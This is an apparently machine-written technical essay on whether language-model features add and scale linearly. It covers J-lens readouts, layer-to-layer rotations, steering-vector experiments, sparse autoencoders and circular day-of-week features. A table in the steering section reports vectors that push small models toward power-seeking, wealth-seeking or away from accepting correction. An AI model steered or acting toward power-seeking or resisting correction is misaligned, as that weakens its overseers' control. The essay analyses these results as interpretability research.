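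A feature can therefore have one representation that the model uses to answer questions and another that it uses for routine text prediction. Nanda offers a plausible reason. A shared direction in each layer is efficient when many parts of a network write and read a concept, just as a common interface is efficient for programmers, but if only one part writes it and only one other part reads it, any direction that works for both will do. Editing the shared direction then changes the model's answers about a feature without changing everything that depends on that feature.

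### How much the J-lens leaves out

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Only a small fraction of the directions that sparse autoencoders find in the same model line up with J-lens vectors. The other features are also directions, so a feature can be linear without being in the J-lens set. Many of them concern syntax and bookkeeping, which the model uses to produce text but seldom needs to mention in it.

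A small share of the variance can have a large effect on the model's answer. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction of the intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split it into two parts. The part built from J-lens vectors carried roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer as intended in 28% of cases. This rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-lens coefficients at their original values, so the remainder worked mostly by changing those coefficients in later layers.

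They also removed the ten most active of these vectors at every position across a range of layers. They exempted tokens the model was about to output, so that any loss of performance wouldn't simply come from deleting the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell close to zero, and summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage about as well as before. A linear account based on J-lens vectors therefore explains some important behaviour but leaves much of the model's routine work unexplained.

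Part of the gap comes from the lens's vocabulary, because J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens. The lens shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" even though the model represents the whole word. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word, subtracting the overall average and multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven using these vectors changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names couldn't do this. The new lens works for concepts of up to four tokens, but it sometimes shows the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

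Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that they can build by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a vector space, because the sum of two of its points may need 50 vectors and the negative of a point usually lies outside it. It is closer to a description of which activations occur than to Millidge's latent space, where we can add and scale vectors freely.

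An experiment with word lists shows that the contents of the middle layers differ greatly from a running sum of the words read. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the middle layers at a given comma. When all the words were animals, the readout soon contained nearly the whole set of 80, including animals the model had not yet read. After the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The model seems to represent the current category rather than add up the items. Adding them up is unnecessary because attention can retrieve earlier words from their own positions.

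### Coordinates that turn from layer to layer

Even if every middle layer has useful directions, these can differ from layer to layer. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how they change in small transformers with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. From one layer to the next, a set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees. A single rotation for each step predicted the new directions with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.76 for assuming no change. Oskin fitted the rotations to ordinary activations, so the high R² isn't a result of fitting them to the concepts.

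A rotation is a linear map, so it preserves addition and scaling. If the vectors for "red" and "square" add correctly in one layer, they still do after both rotate in the same way. The rotation is compatible with Millidge's view, but it means that a feature's vector in one layer poorly predicts its direction in other layers, which matters for steering. If successive rotations are unrelated, the cosine similarity between a feature's current and original directions is multiplied by about 0.87 at each layer and falls to about 0.5 after five layers. One of Millidge's readers had noticed a similar but slower drift in a different model.

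Claude's directions also change with depth. The cosine similarity between a token's J-lens vector and its unembedding vector is near zero at the start of the middle band, reaches about 0.7 some 20 layers later and approaches 1 at the end. The comparison that sorted Claude's layers into three blocks uses only the similarities among vectors within each layer. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together leaves these similarities unchanged, so the middle block could be one geometric arrangement of concepts whose coordinates change from layer to layer.

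This doesn't hold for the whole activation. Between layers 1 and 6 of Oskin's models, the best single rotation explained only 33% of the change, and 81% of the resulting activation was new content. The layers rotate existing concepts almost rigidly while adding new information.

### When the answer appears

The last layers also change the activations more by adding to them than by rotating them. In Oskin's models, the final answer became and remained the logit lens's top token at layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and for 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. Across the final layers, the best rotation explained 38% of the change, and the activations grew to 1.74 times their previous length, which a rotation can't do. The last few feed-forward layers added almost all of the answer.

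Oskin argues that models keep earlier content away from the output directions because attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors already contained next-token predictions, averaging would mix one position's prediction into another's. Rotating attention's vectors by 10 degrees toward the output directions raised the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the two rotations raised the error by about the same amount.

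This is good evidence that the position of the content matters, but Oskin overstates the case in calling that content invisible to the unembedding. The models have 50,257 token vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, so there is probably no direction perpendicular to all of them. Oskin measured the angle between what a layer's contribution would predict and what the model finally predicts. A layer that contributed "spider" as an intermediate step towards "8" could also produce an angle close to 90 degrees. His models are much smaller than Claude, and only five of the nine training runs produced a usable model.

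Intermediate steps also appear at different depths. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In this example, 21 reaches the top of the J-lens ranking around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the activations and confirmed that these depths matter for the computation.

No single cut therefore separates encoding from decoding for every feature. If we cut at layer 75, the latent vector contains 21, and the decoder still has to double it and add 7. If we cut at layer 85, it contains 42 and only the addition is left. A sequence of related latent spaces describes this better than a single one. Features could add and scale at every layer, but the later layers would still have to do any arithmetic or fact recall that the earlier ones had not done.

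The sequence also restarts with every token the model writes. When Claude writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, each intermediate result returns to the first layer as text. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-lens vectors hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered the same problems directly.

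## What happens when feature directions are added and scaled inside a language model?

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude, the size of the edit depended on how much of each concept the activation already contained. In ordinary steering, the researcher chooses the size, and can therefore test whether scaling up a vector strengthens its feature in proportion and whether adding two vectors produces both changes. Millidge's view requires both properties, so steering tests it more directly than any other experiment on language models.

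### How to steer a model

Suppose we want to make a model sound joyful. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use this procedure:

1. Collect 500 texts that express joy and 500 that don't. The second set can express the opposite, or it can be whatever the model writes from an empty prompt.
2. Run the model on all of them, record the residual stream at one layer, and average it over the tokens of each text.
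3. Subtract one average from the other: v = mean(joyful) − mean(other).
4. On a new prompt, add the vector at every position: h′ = h + αv, where α is the steering strength.
5. Let the model write, and have another language model judge whether the result is joyful.

Like the smile vector for faces, v also picks up any other systematic difference between the two sets, such as informality.

Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and computed v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues then averaged over many pairs. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic instead used directions from a sparse autoencoder and fixed a feature's coefficient at a chosen value. In their best-known example, they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. This example shows that steering can work, but we also need to know how often it works and what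 happens at other strengths.

If the latent space were exactly linear, adding αv would strengthen the feature in proportion to α, leave other features alone and do the same for every input. Adding αv + βw would change each of the two features as much as adding its vector alone. The probability of a word still couldn't keep growing in proportion to α, because it can't exceed 1. At the last layer, a steering vector changes the log-odds in proportion to α, so each unit of α multiplies the odds by the same number. If the odds of a joyful word start at 1 to 100 and each unit multiplies them by ten, its probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%, even with perfect linearity.

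### Does it work reliably for simple concepts?

The most careful evidence for steering comes from an audit of methods. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To steer toward Paris, they subtracted the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about Paris. They then measured how the vector changed

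log P(Paris words) − log P(Tokyo words)

on neutral prompts. A concept passed only if its own vector raised this difference, the vector for the other concept lowered it, and random vectors did neither. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested the vectors on others.

In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed the steering test. Steering also worked in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more. The smallest average effect in those larger models was 4.5, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If the effect is a difference in natural log-odds, that multiplies the odds of the target over the alternative by about 90. Cities, people and objects were easier to steer toward than abstractions. In one example, a Paris vector steered a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower while the text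 stayed fluent.

The audit also shows that steering experiments can easily mislead. When Wu and colleagues used a fixed layer, a fixed coefficient and the probability of a single token, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the same coefficient changed some models more than others, because the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's. When they corrected any one of the three choices, the trend was no longer statistically significant. They can't rule out a moderate increase with size, since the confidence interval for the effect of doubling model size runs from −0.11 to 0.73.

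The results depended heavily on layer and steering strength. At one hand-picked setting, the share of concepts that passed in the five Qwen3 models was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no direction, because the vector might have worked at another layer or strength. In all five models, the best layer was about 80% of the way through the network. Only a short part of the decoder remains after that point, so success there is weaker evidence for Millidge's view than success in the middle layers would be.

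Other papers compare how well different methods steer. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and other baselines, concludes that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In response, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same benchmark on a Gemma model from Google and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. This dispute matters for controlling models but has little bearing on linearity, because a difference of averages and a direction from a sparse autoencoder are both vectors added to the activations. Prompting works through the encoder as well as the decoder, so a good prompt can beat a good vector even if the decoder handles sums correctly.

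### What happens as the dose grows?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α, the scale of an added direction v, in a much simplified model. The model assigns each context a vector h and computes the scores of all tokens as U(h + αv), where U is the unembedding. They treat each concept as a set of tokens and assume perfect training. The decoder's only nonlinear step is the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

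Even so, most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely. For example, suppose the only tokens are "table", with a score of 4 at every steering strength α, "glad", with a score of 2 + α, and "ecstatic", with a score of −2 + 2α. The probability of "glad" is 12% at α = 0, 58% at α = 3 and 2% at α = 8, where "ecstatic" has 98%. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises throughout, from 12% to 79% to nearly 100%. A fall in a token's probability under strong steering is therefore not evidence against linearity.

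Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched these predictions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength α. As α increased, the share of completions that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. It sometimes deviated from this shape because punctuation became the most likely output and the text degenerated. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

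Wu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a linear decoder. As they increased the strength, the difference between the two log-probabilities rose until a low to intermediate strength and then declined. Competition from other tokens can't explain the decline, because it lowers both log-probabilities equally. In the simplified model, the difference would keep growing in proportion to α, so the decline must come from the layers that model leaves out.

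Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For a perfectly trained model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the prediction error grows for small α as

increase in error ≈ ½ α² × average variance of M,

where M is the amount by which one unit of v raises or lowers each token's score. There is no term proportional to α because training has already minimised the error, and near a minimum small changes cost almost nothing. A tenth of the dose costs only about a hundredth as much. On a million tokens of web text, the measured error was U-shaped around zero in all the models. This explains why moderate steering can leave a text fluent while strong steering ruins it.

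At very large strengths, the error stops growing because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale activations to a roughly standard length before each computation. If αv is perpendicular to h and ten times as long, h accounts for only about 10% of the rescaled vector's length. As α keeps growing, the final scores approach U norm(v), whatever the prompt. This rescaling limits how far any feature can scale, even one with a perfect direction.

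### Small doses that change almost nothing

Scaling can also fail at the other end of the range. When Gurnee and colleagues mixed two countries at Claude's input, the middle layers jumped from one to the other, but this didn't show what later layers do with a mixture of activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had already tried something close to that. They ran a model on two prompts, took the activations A and B at the last position after the first layer, and replaced A with

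A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1.

Janiak and colleagues measured how far the final activation of a small Qwen2 model moved as they interpolated between the activations of two prompts. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", which lead to different continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate. They conclude that activations lie in large stable regions where the model's output hardly varies.

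They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Training therefore made the decoder less linear between unrelated activations. When they mixed activations after the seventh of 28 layers, the change was smoother but still contained a jump. They had seen similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

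This doesn't refute Millidge's conjecture, because the difference between two unrelated prompts isn't a feature, and a point halfway between them need not mean anything. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested feature directions in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They computed each direction by averaging the differences between at least 30 pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", then rotated an early activation toward it while keeping the activation's length fixed. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, small rotations toward a feature direction again had almost no effect on later layers. Larger rotations did have an effect, and it was greater for feature directions than for random ones at the same angle.

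Because of the flat stretch, or plateau, adding half the vector can have much less than half the effect. Averages over many prompts can hide this. If each prompt switches abruptly to a joyful continuation at a different vector strength, the share of joyful completions rises smoothly even though no single completion becomes gradually more joyful. S-shaped averages are therefore weaker evidence of scaling than they appear.

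Plateaus may be useful to the network. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so each active one produces a small false signal for others, which the network can suppress by ignoring weak signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possible explanation, that later layers pull unusual activations back toward typical ones.

### Adding two vectors

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also combined vectors. They gave the model the prompt "The other day I met someone who" and steered it toward poverty, toward femininity, or toward both. With the poverty vector, the model described a man who begged for food. With the femininity vector, it described a woman with earrings, and with both, a homeless woman who slept on the street. Additivity predicts this result, but it is a single example.

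Their main experiment measured how much of a mixture it takes to leave the plateau. Let x and y be the amounts of two vectors in a mixture, each divided by the amount that would be enough by itself. They found that the edge of the plateau fits the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If the later layers were linear and the two effects perpendicular, p would be 2 by Pythagoras' theorem, and an even mixture would need 0.71 of each vector. If each feature had a completely separate threshold, p would be infinite, and the mixture would need the full amount of both.

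For 318 pairs of feature directions, the median exponent p was 2.3, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The exponents also stayed above 2 in five other models. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs 0.74 of each vector, about 5% more than at p = 2, so the departure from linearity is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that it would be larger along the model's true feature directions, which their vectors only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

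This result partly supports Millidge and partly contradicts him. The network responds differently to certain directions, as it should if they represent features. But its response has thresholds, which an exactly linear response can't have. The experiment measured only how much later activations changed, so it doesn't show whether the combined changes had the right meaning.

Combining styles is harder. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vectors for different traits vary greatly in length, so one can dominate a sum, and that many aren't perpendicular. At one layer, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" had 0.46. If we scale each vector to length one and add "concise" and "expert", the sum extends only 0.55 along each of them, which weakens both traits. The sum of "casual" and "empathetic" extends 1.46 along each, which exaggerates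 both.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares several remedies, including one that removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first. With "concise" first, the sum then has a component of 1 along "concise" but only 0.35 along "expert". This removes the conflict but weakens whichever trait comes second.

These overlaps don't show that addition fails. Expert answers may tend to be long, in which case a vector computed from them will include some length, and even a decoder that added perfectly would produce this conflict. To test additivity fairly, researchers would need examples in which expertise and length vary independently.

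*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that simply adding steering vectors worked reliably for combinations of attributes such as output language and conciseness, when each vector had a suitable layer and strength. Earlier studies had found anything from destructive interference to mild success, which the paper attributes to poor choices of layer and strength. But if the vectors enter at different layers, the later one is added to activations that the earlier one has already changed, so success doesn't show that the two features add within one latent space.

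### Why the same vector can help or backfire

Steering can work well on average even when its effect differs greatly between inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each input separately in 40 datasets. On some inputs, steering pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The amount of variation depended partly on the dataset. Across datasets, the variation in a Llama model and the variation in a Qwen model had a correlation of 0.47, or 0.49 when the test conditions differed from those used to compute the vectors.

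*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks for the cause of this unreliability in the model's activations. Braun steered a Llama 2 model on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the vector's direction separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples.

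A small example shows why the first measure matters. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 2) and the other half by (1, −2). The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to either difference. Adding it moves every activation partly in the right direction but leaves each one 2 units away from its target. If later layers depend mainly on the second coordinate, steering will do almost nothing.

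The first measure is much like the test for a constant direction, applied to behaviours instead of the colour of a shape. Braun's result supports the reasoning behind the linear view, because adding the average displacement works when the displacements agree and tends to fail when they don't. It also counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because some behaviours have no displacement that is similar for all inputs. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple an approximation of a behaviour.

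He also found that writing the training prompts in different ways produced vectors that had distinct directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but have the same effect if later layers use only the first coordinate.

### Do curved paths work better?

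If the right displacement depends on the starting point, a method that adapts to it might steer better. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, first map an activation h to a smaller set of coordinates φ(h), computed from products of up to two or three of its entries. They add the steering vector there and map the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αu) + r.

Here u is the steering vector in the new coordinates, φ⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of φ, and r restores the part of h that the new coordinates can't represent. A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved path in the original space, and the path's direction depends on h.

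Curved steering, like the Linearizer, replaces ordinary addition with addition in other coordinates. If it works, the features are linear only after an extra map, which is a weaker result than Millidge claims, though the map is much more restricted than an arbitrary invertible network.

Raval and colleagues compared the method with ordinary steering in two small models. For four behaviours, they measured how much the probability of the answer matching the behaviour increased on a two-choice question. For four traits, another model scored open-ended responses from 0 to 100, and they reported the increase in that score.

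| | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
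| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions. On open-ended responses, curved steering did better in three of the eight comparisons, linear steering did better in four, and one was a tie. The abstract's claim that the curved method "consistently outperforms" the linear one is therefore too strong.

The largest gains are also hard to interpret. Straight steering had almost no effect on Phi's two-choice answers, although it greatly changed the same model's open-ended responses. Steering depends heavily on layer and strength, so the baseline may have used a poor setting for these questions. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation, and their main results don't compare the two methods using equal amounts of it. They also didn't test models with more than 4 billion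 parameters.

They also argue that activation spaces in general are curved. They trained VAEs on activations and divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the VAE's latent space, and they reject linearity when this ratio is far from 1. But a decoder that multiplied every latent vector by 5 would give a ratio of 5 in a flat space, and a linear map that stretched some directions more than others would give different ratios for different pairs of points. Like Arvanitidis and colleagues, they also count the decoder's uncertainty as distance. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether features add and scale.

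They also sorted activations for the behaviour of accepting correction into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall vector. This resembles the fragmented linearity of image models, where the direction from "two" to "three" depended on the kind of picture.

### Concepts or probable answers?

Steering may also backfire because the vector represents something other than its label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* for behaviours such as answering correctly, safely or without bias. They group all the texts that give the same answer to a question into an answer basin. The basin of "four" would include "4", "It's four" and "Two and two make four". The basin's mass is the total probability that the model assigns to these texts.

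A competent model usually assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a wrong one. Subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones may therefore produce a vector that separates probable answers from improbable ones. Yu and colleagues claim that such vectors mostly do this.

To separate the two possibilities, they trained linear probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the goal of scoring the more probable answer higher. On a set of science questions, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the correct answer highest 78% of the time. Ranking answers by their average log-probability per token was right only 50% of the time. The probe's training data contained no correct answers, so it can't have learned a direction for correctness from the labels.

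For the steering test, they computed a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. Squaring the odds would have a similar effect, turning 2 to 1 into 4 to 1 and 1 to 2 into 1 to 4.

This could explain some of the reversals in earlier experiments, although Yu and colleagues tested steering in only one small model and on two datasets. It is compatible with a linear latent space, since a direction can also represent the probability of an answer. But if the lie detector that Millidge hoped for measured the probability the model assigns to an answer, it would fail when the model is confidently wrong.

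The explanation doesn't extend to simple concepts, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that it does. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, the Paris vector favoured Paris over Tokyo, and the Tokyo vector did the opposite on the same neutral prompts. If the vectors merely strengthened whichever answer was already more probable, both would have favoured the same city. The evidence that a steering vector represents the concept it is labelled with is therefore much stronger for "Paris" than for "correct".

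## Which parts of an activation are not a sum of single directions?

Steering adds a vector to an activation regardless of what the activation already contains. This makes most sense if the activation is itself a sum of such vectors:

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

W₁ is the direction of feature 1, the number x₁ is the strength of that feature in the current input, and b is a constant vector. For any one input, most of the strengths are zero because few features are relevant to it. For example, a sentence about soup rarely involves chess or tax law.

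The formula for an activation as a sum of single directions is hard to check because nobody knows the true features in advance. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which leave part of almost every activation unexplained. Some features that researchers understand quite well, such as the days of the week, also seem to need more than one direction.

### Three features in a plane

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a language model stores more than d features, as the superposition hypothesis holds, their directions can't all be perpendicular.

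The smallest example has three features in a plane, with vectors of length one that point 120 degrees apart. Each vector then has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the others. Suppose b is zero and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The activation is W₁, and taking its dot product with the three vectors gives the readings

1, −0.5, −0.5.

The two false readings are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5, 0, so the right features are active but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time.

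### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their vectors. They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a probe whose dot product with the activation gives that feature's strength to within some error ε.

Suppose there are m features, at most k of them are present at once, and no strength exceeds 1. Up to constant factors, the number of dimensions depends on the readout as follows:

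- with a nonlinear readout, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough;
- with a linear readout, k² log m dimensions are enough;
- with a linear readout, at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

In every case the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis. But a linear readout is much more sensitive than a nonlinear one to how many features are present at once. Going from 10 to 20 features present at once roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a nonlinear readout, and triples or quadruples the number needed for a linear one.

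The k² comes from interference. If any two feature vectors have a dot product of at most μ, each feature present adds an error of at most μ to every other reading, so k features add at most kμ. To keep the total within ε, μ can be at most ε/k. For m random directions to overlap this little, the space needs about 4 log(m)/μ² dimensions, or 4k² log(m)/ε². With a million features, 20 present at a time and an allowed error of 0.5, this is about 88,000 dimensions, far more than the few thousand typical of today's models.

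Real models may need far fewer dimensions, because the calculation covers the worst possible set of 20 features, in which all the errors add up. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Twenty errors of this size with random signs add up to only about 0.07. A linear readout can therefore work well for most inputs and still fail for a few combinations of features.

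The theorem matters for both the encoder and the decoder in Millidge's view. An encoder could produce an exact sum of feature vectors that is too crowded for a linear probe to read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a feature is stored nonlinearly. The decoder would also have difficulty reading such a sum, because each of its layers begins with linear readouts. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change the growth rate for features that are either on or off.

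The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the feature's own direction. If "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), then the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover the strength of each feature exactly. Each probe only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector.

### Estimating the sum

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature vectors from activations alone. It computes strengths from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from them:

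x = σ(E(h − b) + c)
ĥ = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

E is a matrix, c is a constant vector, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most strengths to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest 50. Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices to make ĥ close to h while keeping few strengths nonzero. Researchers then look at the texts for which each strength is nonzero and try to name the feature.

To test whether the missing part matters, researchers replace h with ĥ and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites a finding that these reconstructions hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation toward another. The errors therefore do affect the model's predictions, but they aren't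 unusually harmful.

Engels and colleagues studied the error h − ĥ in Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a matrix to predict the error from the activation, and it explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A linear probe could also predict the squared length of the error, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Autoencoders with more directions mostly had large errors on the same tokens as those with fewer.

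The part of the error that a matrix can predict may consist largely of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, if the number of active features was fixed. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So larger dictionaries may never recover some of the information that the model uses.

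An autoencoder can leave an error that no matrix can predict even when every activation is an exact sum of directions, so such an error doesn't prove that the rest of the activation is anything else. For example, an autoencoder that has learned the three vectors at 120 degrees perfectly, and reads them with dot products and a ReLU, reconstructs W₁ exactly but turns W₁ + W₂ into half of that sum. No matrix can predict this error, because it is zero for each feature alone and large for the pair.

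Engels and colleagues tested whether a weak encoder was causing the error by keeping the learned directions and using a slower search to choose their strengths for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are what we would expect if the two parts were of different kinds, but they are too small to show that they are.

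One test favours the additive formula. If the features are nearly perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, then each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to the activation's squared length, and a linear probe can add up these amounts. The probe predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, but did notably worse on the unpredictable part of the error.

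### Random directions do almost as well

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations built from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and added up about 20 of them for each activation. Some features occurred much more often than others, as in real text.

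Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, the best kind found 99.9% of them, while another found only 3 of 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 directions on real activations, mainly from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its random initial directions W throughout training. The second could adjust them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The third kept its random initial matrix E, which determines which inputs activate each feature.

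| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The handicapped versions are less random than they sound. Each trains the half that isn't frozen, so random directions can still have meaningful triggers. In the version where a direction may move to a cosine of 0.8 from its start, it can also turn by up to 37 degrees. If the starting directions are evenly spread, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and a 37-degree turn can raise this to about 0.67. The version with completely fixed directions doesn't allow any turning, and Korznikov and colleagues found it competitive too.

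These results weaken the evidence both for and against Millidge's view. A high score on these measures doesn't show that activations are sums of meaningful directions, because a large dictionary of mostly arbitrary directions scores nearly as well. Failing to find the features doesn't count against the view either, because most of the autoencoders missed most of the features even in the artificial data, where every activation was exactly a sum of feature directions.

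### Why "one day later" has no direction

Features that researchers already understand pose a different problem. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

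Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday lies at an angle of 0. Seven days divide 360 degrees into steps of 51.4 degrees, so the position of day n, counting Monday as 0, is

(cos 51.4n°, sin 51.4n°).

The step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). The step from Thursday to Friday has the same length but points 154 degrees away from the first, because it starts three days later. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a point 1.76 units from the centre, at an angle that is still closest to Thursday's but has moved towards Wednesday's rather than Friday's. Averaging all seven steps doesn't give a common "next day" step either, because they go once around the circle and add up to zero.

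No fixed vector therefore means "one day later". But we can get from any day to the next by rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees around the circle's centre. A rotation is a matrix multiplication, so "one day later" is a linear operation on the two coordinates, though not one that a steering vector can perform. A fixed vector can change Monday to Tuesday, and the circle's geometry doesn't prevent that vector from working in every sentence.

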